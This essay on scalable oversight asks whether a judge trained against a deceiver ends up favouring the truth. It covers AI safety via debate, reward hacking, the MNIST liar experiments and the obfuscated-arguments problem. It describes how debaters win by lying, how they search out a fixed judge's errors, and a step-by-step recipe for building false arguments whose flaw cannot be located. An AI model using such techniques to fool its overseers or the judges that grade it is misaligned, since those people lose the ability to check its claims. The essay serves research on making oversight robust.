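# Does an arms race between a judge and a deceiver favor the truth?

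## The two arguments and what each assumes

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on work their supervisors cannot fully check. Several of its methods rely on competition. One AI model makes a claim, another may attack it, and a judge with less knowledge or time than either model decides whether to believe it. Researchers use the verdicts as rewards to train the models, and in some methods they also train the judge. A model may argue for something false, either because the researchers assigned it that side or because doing so earned more reward.

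It is not obvious whether the judge or the deceiver wins in the long run. One argument is that a judge who keeps learning must win, because false claims, and only false claims, can be refuted. The opposing argument is that the deceiver stays ahead, because it can always search for an error the judge has not yet learned to catch.

### A program, a critic and a judge

A software contractor delivers a program of 40,000 lines and claims that it has no bugs. The customer cannot read it all, so she hires a critic. The contractor gets the fee if she accepts the program, and the critic gets it if the critic persuades her that the program is faulty. The customer is the *judge*, the person or model that decides whether to accept a claim (called the *verifier* in some papers). A *deceiver* is a player rewarded for getting the judge to accept something false or reject something true. The contractor is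 a deceiver if he hides a crash he knows about, and the critic is a deceiver if they have found nothing and make up a story about lost customer data.

A *refutation* is evidence or an argument that shows a claim is false, such as an input that crashes the program. The frightening story is a *spurious refutation*, a meritless objection that may still persuade the judge to reject a true claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly divides a critic's mistakes into missed flaws and fabricated objections.

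A judge is *complete* if it accepts true claims when someone argues them honestly, and *sound* if it rejects false claims however anyone argues them. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a judge can be complete by accepting every claim or sound by rejecting every claim. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) require soundness only against deceivers from the same model family as the honest player. Even so, they consider a perfectly robust verifier unrealistic, whether model or human, and settle for approximate versions of both properties.

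The fee makes the game between contractor and critic *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one wins, the other loses. In machine learning the judge often gives a score instead of a yes or no, so that one player receives r and the other 1 − r. The payoffs then add up to 1 instead of 0, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a fixed total leaves the equilibria unchanged. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The hope behind these games is that honest play is the equilibrium, so that a player would gain nothing by starting to lie. Even if it is, training may not reach it.

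A *frozen judge* does not change while the other players train against it. A *co-trained judge* is updated too, either in alternation with the players or at the same time. The usual danger with a frozen judge is *reward hacking*, which means raising the judge's score without doing the intended task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to the way a judge compresses many qualities into one score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can then get the same score, and training drifts toward whichever is easier to produce.

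### The argument for truth

This argument is about a judge who keeps learning.

1. A false claim has a flaw. If the program crashes on some input, that input exists whatever the contractor says.
2. Someone can point to the flaw, and the critic has a reason to, since the fee depends on it.
3. The judge, once she sees the flaw, knows it for one. The customer runs the program on the input and watches it crash.
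4. The judge learns from the episode. Next time she tests for crashes of that kind before she pays, and a contractor who wants to cheat her needs a new trick.
5. A true claim has no flaw to point to. An objection that denies it is itself a false claim, so the earlier steps apply to the objection, and the judge learns to discount others like it.
6. Lies therefore keep losing value while true claims keep theirs, and a player who cares only about reward ends up telling the truth.

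In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base their proposal on a claim close to steps 2 and 3, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat it as an empirical matter. Step 4 matters more than it seems to, because catching one lie achieves little if the next one takes no effort. For the argument to work, each caught lie must rule out a whole family of similar lies, and the deceiver must eventually run out of families.

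### The counterargument

1. Every judge that anyone can build makes some errors.
2. The space where those errors lie is vast. A page of 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take more than 10^2,300 forms. No training set covers a noticeable part of that.
3. The judge has to be right about every argument, and the deceiver needs only one on which the judge is wrong.
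4. The deceiver moves after the judge. Between updates the judge stands still, and the deceiver trains against that version, with the verdicts showing which attempts worked.
5. When the judge repairs the error, the deceiver searches again. The repair does not guarantee that fewer errors remain, and it may undo an older repair.
6. So at any given time the deceiver either has a lie that the judge accepts or will soon have one.

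A low error rate gives a judge little protection against a deceiver that can search through many arguments. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one false argument in a million. A deceiver that tries a million independent false arguments has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one accepted, and with three million tries the chance is 95 percent.

According to *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by β/α, where β is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer and α is the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. If half of all answers are correct beforehand, β = 0.95 and α = 0.05, acceptance raises the odds from 1 to 19, so 95 percent of accepted answers are correct. But the formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the generator's, and a deceiver that trains on the judge's verdicts breaks this assumption.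 It concentrates on the falsehoods that this judge accepts, so α for those falsehoods rises toward β until acceptance carries no information about whether an answer is correct.

The counterargument also makes assumptions. An error helps the deceiver only once the deceiver finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) argues that training can reinforce an exploit only when the model produces it and the judge rewards it. If the remaining errors are as rare as one in 10^30, blind sampling will never find one in practice, so the judge is safe even though it is fallible. Step 5 therefore requires both that errors remain and that the deceiver can still find them as the judge improves.

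### Why both can be right

The two arguments contradict each other less than they appear to. Steps 1 to 4 of the argument for truth show, at most, that for every argument a in favor of something false, there is some later judge J that rejects it (∀a ∃J). The counterargument is that for every judge J, there is some such argument a that it accepts (∀J ∃a). These claims are compatible and could both stay true forever. Two children who take turns naming a larger number are in the same position, because each can always beat the other's last number.

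The truth wins only if a single judge rejects every false argument the deceiver can find (∃J ∀a). We can't infer that such a judge exists from the fact that each lie is eventually caught, unless we also assume that lessons from old lies apply to new ones.

### Checking an answer and refuting a lie

People who expect the judge to win often appeal to the *generator–verifier asymmetry*, the gap in difficulty between producing an answer and checking one. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains the gap as the effort of searching for an answer, since anyone with a checker can generate answers by proposing candidates and testing each one. Whether some cleverer method can always avoid this search is the P versus NP question of complexity theory.

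All of this compares finding a right answer with checking it. An arms race depends instead on how hard it is to invent a convincing falsehood and how hard it is to refute one, and refuting is often harder. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, as Wei also observes, and a person can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, though testing it would take years. He cites Brandolini's law, the rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. A deceiver will also choose falsehoods that are hard to reject. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) remark in *The Future of Facts* that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

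*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that checking a program was once thought easier than producing one, but that for coding agents the reverse is now true. Sophisticated candidate programs have become easy to produce, and checking them reliably is the harder problem. The paper concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so the verifier has to develop along with the generator. In support it cites Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide any nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs do. The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because a customer does not have to accept arbitrary programs and can reject any that comes without an argument she can follow.

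A good reply in favor of truth is that the labor can be divided, with the critic finding flaws and the judge confirming them. Finding a security hole in 40,000 lines of code may take weeks, but confirming a correct report of one is often quick. This works for each hole the critic reports, but the customer still doesn't know whether there are others that nobody has found. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my ai model delta compared to christiano* makes a related distinction between "verification is easier than generation" and "verification is easy", and objects that the post addresses only the second. The post's author argues in the same discussion that the work can't be handed over if safety depends on even one property that is hard to verify.

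### What a refutation looks like depends on the claim

"This program has no bugs" is a claim about every input, so one failing input refutes it, but proving it requires an argument that covers all inputs. Testing cannot replace that argument. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Edsger Dijkstra concluded in *Structured programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

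The reverse is true of the claim "This program has a bug." One failing input proves it, but refuting it takes the argument about all inputs. So a false claim that a program has no bugs has a short refutation, while a false claim that it has one may have no refutation that the customer could get through. This is a problem for step 5 of the argument for truth, because when the critic falsely says that there is a fault somewhere in the billing code, the honest contractor has nothing short to point to.

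The judge can fix much of this by deciding who has to prove what. If she ignores every alleged bug that comes without a failing input, the vague accusation no longer works. Similarly, someone who sees only the product of two large primes would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but can check this quickly if the factors are attached. Many claims, however, come with no proof that is quick to check, including "This code will be easy to maintain" and the claim about the diet.

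A true claim about all cases can also never be confirmed as decisively as a false one can be refuted. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI agents in economic theory, notes that a verifier's failure to break a claim shows only that the attempts it made didn't work. Surviving those attempts is evidence for the claim, but how strong that evidence is depends on how good the attempts were.

### Five conditions

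Asking of each step in the argument for truth what would make it fail yields five conditions. No theorem stands behind the list.

1. A refutation of the false claim exists.
2. A critic can find it.
3. The judge recognizes it.
4. It teaches the judge something that carries over to new lies.
5. Refuting pays better than bluffing.

Whether a refutation exists depends on the form of the claim, as with the bugs, and a refutation only counts if it is short enough to present. A proof of the whole program wouldn't help the customer if it took a century to read.

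Whether the critic finds the refutation depends on how strong it is relative to the deceiver. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is too strong, it may lie in ways the other cannot refute, and they suggest using the same model for both sides. Equal strength may still not be enough, because a contractor who plants a fault knows where it is, while an equally skilled critic has to search for it.

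To recognize refutations, the judge must accept real ones and reject spurious ones, because a customer who believes every objection will reject the good programs along with all the bad ones.

The argument needs the carry-over premise to get from "every lie gets caught eventually" to "one judge catches them all". Whether that premise holds depends on what the judge learns from. If she has *ground-truth labels*, correct answers that someone knows independently of her opinion, they can reliably correct her verdicts. But the methods are meant for questions where nobody has such labels, and Irving and colleagues object to testing debate by training the judge and debaters together because this assumes knowledge of the truth. Without labels, the judge learns from whatever she took to be a refutation, so if she was mistaken, she learns the wrong lesson. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a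 model that adapt to each other without an outside reference can settle into shared shortcuts. A frozen judge learns nothing, so the carry-over premise no longer applies, but she must recognize refutations from the start, whatever the players come up with.

The condition on pay concerns whether the critic searches for a real flaw or bluffs. Suppose a search finds a real flaw with probability f and costs a share c of the fee. The judge accepts a real refutation with probability r and a bluff with probability b. A critic who bluffs at once earns b on average. A critic who searches first, and bluffs only if the search fails, earns f·r + (1 − f)·b − c. Searching therefore earns more only if f(r − b) > c. With r = 0.9, b = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the left side is 0.06, so the critic will skip any search that costs more than 6 percent of the fee. On a true claim f is zero, and the critic can only bluff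 or concede. Conceding earns nothing in a zero-sum game, so a critic who cares only about reward attacks every true claim, and only a low b protects those claims.

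## The 2018 debate game, where a lie is narrowed down until it can be checked

A refutation has to be short enough to present, but a claim that rests on millions of facts seems to have no short refutation. The debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 solves this by having one player dispute a part of the other's claim, then a part of that part, and so on until they are arguing about something small enough for the judge to check.

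### The rules and the central claim

Two AI models, usually called Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. The models train by self play, in which one network plays both sides and learns from its wins and losses, as the best Go programs do. After training, users can ask for an answer without running the debate.

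Nobody tells either model to lie, and both may give the same answer. In one of the paper's examples, two models called Alice and Bob debate where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure at any point and been wrong, so the debate goes on until one player sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns.

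The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing every reason to choose Alaska or Bali, and a player who abandons that line by switching to Hawaii loses. The possible arguments form an enormous tree, but if both players pick their best reply at every turn, the outcome of a single path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't follow the moves of two Go professionals can still count the score at the end and see who is probably stronger.

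The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If experiments support this claim, they also hope that in every equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They hope ordinary training will get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, though they worry that honest debaters might forget how to answer lies. Finally, they hope the trained debaters will be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures, because developers are less likely to use a method that makes their models weaker.

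The central claim alone doesn't establish any of this, partly because "harder" doesn't specify how much harder. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers a variant in which a debater earns one point for refuting the previous statement and loses two if the next statement refutes their own. Calling out a lie raises a debater's expected score only if the refutation is more than twice as likely to succeed as the liar's dishonest reply to it, so a small advantage for the truth would not be enough.

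### Counting the primes up to 16

The paper's best example of narrowing down a lie is counting the primes up to some number. There are six up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says seven. The rules require her to split the range in half and state a count for each half. Bob picks a half whose count he says is false, and she must split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
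|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

After four picks, Alice is left defending the claim that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 = 3 × 3, so Bob wins. The judge only had to add two numbers in each round, to make sure that the halves matched the total, and check one number at the end, instead of counting the primes herself.

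Alice can't avoid being caught by putting the extra prime somewhere else. Two true counts can't add up to a false total, so at every stage her count for at least one half is false. If she had said six and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

Doubling the range adds only one round. A debate over all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits takes 1,000 rounds, and a computer can test the one remaining number in well under a second. The same halving works for a long simulation without randomness. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until the dispute is about a single step.

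### From direct judging to PSPACE

To find out how many kinds of question such a game can settle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time may grow like n² or n³ with the length n of the question, but not like 2ⁿ. They then add moves one at a time.

If the debaters make no moves, the judge works out the answer H(q) to a question q without help. This covers the class P, the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer.

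In a one-move debate, Alice supplies a witness x, such as a completed Sudoku grid, and the judge checks it. The class NP consists of the questions whose answer is yes when some witness passes this check, written ∃x H(q, x).

With two moves, Bob gets a reply y, and Alice is right if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning she can make a statement x that wins against every possible reply. The vacation question works this way if the judge can compare any two destinations, because Alice then wins only if she names a place and Bob can't name a better one.

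Each further move adds another quantifier, so the game can settle harder questions. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting primes and playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns.

The last step relies on a textbook theorem. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a game with a polynomial number of alternating moves and a polynomial-time check H, where the answer is yes exactly when the first player can force H to accept. So if Alice gives a false answer, Bob can reply to whatever she says in a way that makes H reject the final transcript. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the idea of all-powerful players convincing a polynomial-time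 judge already appeared in 1981 work on alternating Turing machines. The proposal to train AI models this way was new in 2018.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, that the judge also needs to read very little. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the computation has about a million steps (2^20), the judge reads 20 bits to find the step Bob chose and 3 more to check it.

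This saves the judge time but doesn't make the debaters' task easier. To pick the false half, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^500 steps, or about 10^150. The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, however much computing power that takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical models to solve every problem in PSPACE. Later researchers had to design other protocols for debaters with limited computing power, and these cover fewer kinds of problem.

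The theorem also holds only if the judge never errs. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes this judge as perfect but short of resources, someone who spots any problem once she has enough information. A single error can make a false answer win. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). There are 31 primes up to 128. Alice says 32 and counts 91 as the extra one. Bob correctly narrows the dispute to 91 in seven picks, but the judge thinks 91 is prime, so Alice wins. If Alice had truthfully said 31, Bob could have steered the dispute to 91 and won. With this judge, best play leads to the answer 32, because she takes 91 for a prime along with the 31 real ones.

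Another turn would let Bob show her that 7 × 13 = 91, but then she has to multiply correctly. However long the debate is, it has to end at something the judge gets right. In the theorem, H is chosen to suit the problem, but people who use debate have to work with the judges they have.

### Digits from six pixels

Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed, so the debaters' extra knowledge stood in for greater intelligence. The researchers had trained the judge, a neural network, to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels, and they did not change it during the debates. One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing nonzero pixels, four or six in total, and the judge chose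 between the two digits.

Before each move, the players simulated 10,000 continuations of the game with full access to the judge, so the liar could test its moves on the same judge it had to fool. The players did not learn from game to game.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's win rate, lie named in advance | Honest player's win rate, lie left open |
|---|---|---|---|
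| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

When the liar had to name its digit in advance, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image, and the honest player got credit only if it won all nine. The rise in accuracy therefore didn't come only from giving the judge two digits to choose from instead of ten.

Requiring the liar to name its false digit in advance made a large difference. Without that requirement, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could switch to a different wrong digit as the pixels appeared. In the prime-counting game, Alice is similarly committed to the counts she states.

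In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and colleagues report that the liar won 11.1 percent of the six-pixel games, mostly by passing the image off as an 8 or a 9. They suspect this happened because players could reveal only nonzero pixels. A black pixel where an 8 has ink would prove that the digit is not an 8, but the honest player could not reveal it. Since the judge is never updated, the same lies would keep working just as well.

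This is encouraging early evidence about a frozen judge, but the setting was very easy. A revealed pixel is always genuine, so the liar can choose which facts to show but can't make any up. The honest player also knew the right answer, because the researchers had assigned it that side.

### When revealing true facts is not enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modeled this kind of game mathematically. The world is a list of features, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. Each debater gives an answer, then reveals one feature per turn for N turns. Lying about a feature doesn't help a debater, because the judge can check one feature. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on the features she sees, except that she ignores why the debaters chose them. The debater whose answer is closer to her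 final belief wins.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater wins, because they can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the worst-case error can be as large as possible.

A hypothetical machine works only if all five of its parts are sound. Each part has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and in fact all five are. With three turns, the honest debater shows that three parts are sound, while the liar talks about the paint, which is irrelevant. Two parts remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that the machine works at ½ × ½, or 25 percent. That is closer to "it doesn't work" than to "it works", so the liar wins without having said anything false about a feature. Debaters who cared only about winning would both answer "25 percent".

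The judge could escape by asking herself why the liar keeps talking about paint. Kovařík and Carey also expect debate to work much better if the rules let debaters make high-level claims that bind them later. The honest debater could then claim that all five parts are sound, and the liar would have to name a faulty one for the judge to inspect. Binding claims like this are why the prime-counting game needs only one check at the end.

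The model also has cases where debate does reasonably well without time for every argument. One is independent evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a particular car. Each argument then multiplies the odds by some factor, both debaters start with their strongest arguments, and the judge's error depends on what each side had no time to present. A lot can still be left out. Suppose the prior odds are even, 20 arguments favor the truth by a factor of 2 each, and three favor the lie by a factor of 4 each. All the evidence together favors the truth by about 16,000 to 1. But after three turns each, the arguments for the truth have multiplied its odds by 8 and those for the lie have divided them by 64, so the judge believes the lie at 8 to 1.

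Debate also does well if each feature matters at most half as much as the one before it. Even if the debaters can reveal only one binary digit of a feature per turn, giving each debater 25 turns reduces the error to at most 1/32 of the largest difference the features could make.

According to the model, if swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Researchers can check for this without knowing the right answer.

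### Do models argue better for what they believe?

In most debate experiments, the "liar" is whichever model was told to defend the wrong answer. But a model that believes the wrong answer isn't lying, and it may defend that answer just as well as its opponent defends the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether models are more convincing when they argue for what they believe.

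They collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times, reworded the questions, and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with three turns each. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

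When both debaters spoke at the same time, their skill mattered a great deal. The strongest model, o3, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80 percent of their debates and Claude Sonnet 4 in 61 percent. But all four models had higher Elo ratings, a measure of skill used in chess, when they argued for their own view than when they argued against it.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the support is weak. The questions have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't show that the truth wins. The judge also picked the same side of a question in 84.5 percent of its verdicts on average, no matter who was arguing, which suggests that its own opinion decided most debates. If the judge tends to share the debaters' opinions, as models trained on similar text may well do, a debater who argues for its own belief often wins because the judge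 already agreed.

Other results from the experiment are less favorable to the claim. When GPT-5-chat compared single arguments without knowing the debaters' beliefs, it rated those that went against the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant. When the debaters spoke in turn instead of simultaneously, the judge clearly favored the second speaker, a warning sign in Kovařík and Carey's model. The researchers also did not train the debaters to win. Training that rewards winning on either side would give a model practice in defending what it doesn't believe, which might shrink any handicap it has in doing so.

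A year later, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions that do have correct answers, about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. For AI judges that had not been given a mistaken view, the effect ranged from a gain of about 6 percentage points for GPT-5.2 to a drop of 24.8 points, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, for the small model Gemma-3-4B.

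The researchers also let panels of three AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. When all three were copies of one model, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer gave it up only 17.7 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the central claim. But panels made up of different models showed the opposite pattern, and these were judges talking among themselves, so the result may reflect conformity more than how hard it is to lie.

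All these experiments leave open how often real judges recognize a refutation. The existence of refutations is much better established. Any false answer to a PSPACE question can be refuted by a line of play that leads to something a reliable judge can check, but the players still have to find it. If Bob can't count primes and picks halves at random, he reaches the 9 in one debate out of 16. For primes up to 2^100, with one false count among them, he would reach the false count about once in 10^30 debates.

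## False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A deceiver can build an argument that must contain a flaw somewhere, without anyone knowing where. Even the deceiver doesn't know, unlike a contractor who plants a fault in a program. Barnes and Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020). They encountered it while testing debate with people in all the roles, and they had no solution.

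### No factor below X and none above it

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, nobody has factored it. But a computer can quickly test whether a number is prime without finding any factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has some. Bob says so. Alice has to defend the opposite, so she picks a number X and makes two statements:

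1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Alice chooses X so that each statement seems about equally likely to be the false one. Bob knows that at least one is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could factor the number, because each answer would halve the range that might contain the smaller factor, and about 1,000 answers would identify it. So he has to guess. Alice then splits the range he picked in the same way, and they continue until the range is small enough for the judge to check. The judge almost certainly finds no factor in it.

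If the judge holds it against Alice that Bob is sure her argument contains an error, Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's honest argument. Bob proves that his primality test works by stating a lemma and showing that the test is reliable if the lemma holds. Alice replies that one of these steps is wrong, though she doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. A failed search for an error is good evidence for his proof, while a failed search for a factor is hardly any evidence for Alice's claim. Barnes and Christiano worry about cases where the honest debater has no such explanation.

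### How to build one

Their recipe for defending a false answer goes roughly like this:

1. Find a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about even odds of being true given that the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure it is substantial enough to support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly have said it.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it.
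4. Defend each of these two points in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false answer, and let A be a statement whose truth both debaters are completely unsure of, such as "the trillion-trillionth digit of π is even". Alice claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it is the second, because it leads from something true to something false; otherwise it is the first. Bob is certain that F is false, but he can't tell which claim to attack because he doesn't know whether A is true.

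Alice can split any statement S into two by choosing another statement B that is equally likely to be true or false. She then claims "if B, then S" and "if that conditional holds, then S". If S is true, both claims are true, and if S is false, exactly one of them is. If she starts with a false statement and splits every statement in each of ten rounds, she ends up with 1,024 statements, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

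### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. To select judges who reasoned well but knew little physics, they required each judge to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

The researchers had already found rules against other kinds of cheating. For instance, dishonest debaters used vague terms and settled on a meaning later, so the rules let an opponent question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. If the teammate's explanation didn't match the debater's later one, the judge could see the contradiction. This doesn't work against an obfuscated argument, which can be clear and consistent in every detail that anyone asks about.

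As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct a false argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were also long and fragile, so those traits didn't help distinguish them from false ones. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each when less than half written out. The largest disagreement over a claim at the bottom of an argument was whether it was about 100 percent or 96 percent likely to be true, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

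The judge therefore sees much the same thing whether or not the argument is honest. One debater presents a complicated argument and says it probably has no flaw, and the other says it probably has one somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and will almost always be correct if it isn't.

An honest expert often can't justify her confidence to a layperson step by step. A physicist may be right to be 90 percent confident in an answer because the question resembles hundreds she has solved, yet be unable to turn that experience into a written argument. A commenter on the post suggested that the debaters could argue about whether an argument looks obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may rest on the same kind of experience and be just as hard to justify.

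These debates show that people can build such arguments, but not how often the arguments would fool a judge or defeat a determined critic. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. They were also less sure that the technique helped a dishonest debater in debates without a fixed structure, because the debater has easier tricks there.

### What random checks can find

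Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the false one. If she initially thought the argument was equally likely to have no flaw or one flaw, 20 checks that find no flaw raise her confidence in it from 50 to only 50.5 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of finding the flaw, she would need to check 990 steps, so the debaters would have saved her almost no work.

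Now suppose that the conclusion can be false only if at least a quarter of the supporting claims are false. If it is false, the chance that 16 random checks all miss a false claim is at most 0.75^16, or about 1 percent, so the judge finds one about 99 percent of the time, whether there are a hundred claims or a million.

Barnes and Christiano drew the same distinction. A judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for a search to find even a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They believed that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

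### Noticing an error without being able to name it

Bob's problem, knowing that something is wrong but not what, also arises without a cunning opponent. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) looked for this problem in language models they had trained to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques.

In one experiment, a model chose between two of its own answers. In one version, it picked the answer it judged less flawed. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, and the choice depended on whether a human found the critiques valid and how severe the flaws were. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect flaws that it can't explain to a human. This happened with summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. On summaries,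 the gap between the two methods stayed about the same as the models grew.

Such a gap doesn't prove that the model has found a flaw it can't put into words. As Saunders and colleagues point out, a model might recognize a careless author's writing style and mark the summary down without noticing any error. Still, the model's critiques helped readers find flaws that human writers had deliberately planted in summaries. Readers with the critiques found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for readers without them.

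Models have improved greatly since 2022, but they still often fail to find the flaw in a hard proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested eleven models on 888 model-written proofs at the level of university courses and doctoral exams. GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1 percent when its reasons also had to agree with those of expert mathematicians, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on a wrong or incomplete reason. Across all eleven models, this requirement lowered the figure by an average of 12.3 percentage points. The proofs were harder to judge than usual, because the researchers had selected ones on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed.

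Some of this gap may come from disagreement about what the error is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects flawed solutions in medicine, science, programming and other fields, with experts' notes on what is wrong. Even when the model o3 was given the correct solution alongside the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the expert's only 78.5 percent of the time on difficult science questions. The hardest cases were arguments about Python programs that reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40 percent of these, and human experts identified it in 26 percent.

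How a verifier is trained affects whether the flaws it reports are real. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that a verifier rewarded only for matching an expert's score on a flawed proof could earn full reward while inventing the flaws. They trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and made the verifier's reward depend on this check as well. The second model's average rating of the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

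This teaches a critic to report flaws it can find. It doesn't help Bob with RSA-2048, where he can only honestly report that he doesn't know. The rules of the debate have to change to handle that case.

### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy, used in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write out every step of her argument. Bob checks them all, and a human judges only a step that Bob disputes. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs an unreasonable amount of computing. If a problem can be solved in a polynomial number of steps, the honest debater wins with polynomial effort, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. For example, a person could read a fixed number of sentences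 from each legal contract to supervise the model that drafts them.

Alice's trick with RSA-2048 no longer works under this rule. To show step by step that the number has no factors, she could try every possible divisor up to its square root, but that would take about 10^308 divisions, while Bob's proof that the primality test works fits on a few pages.

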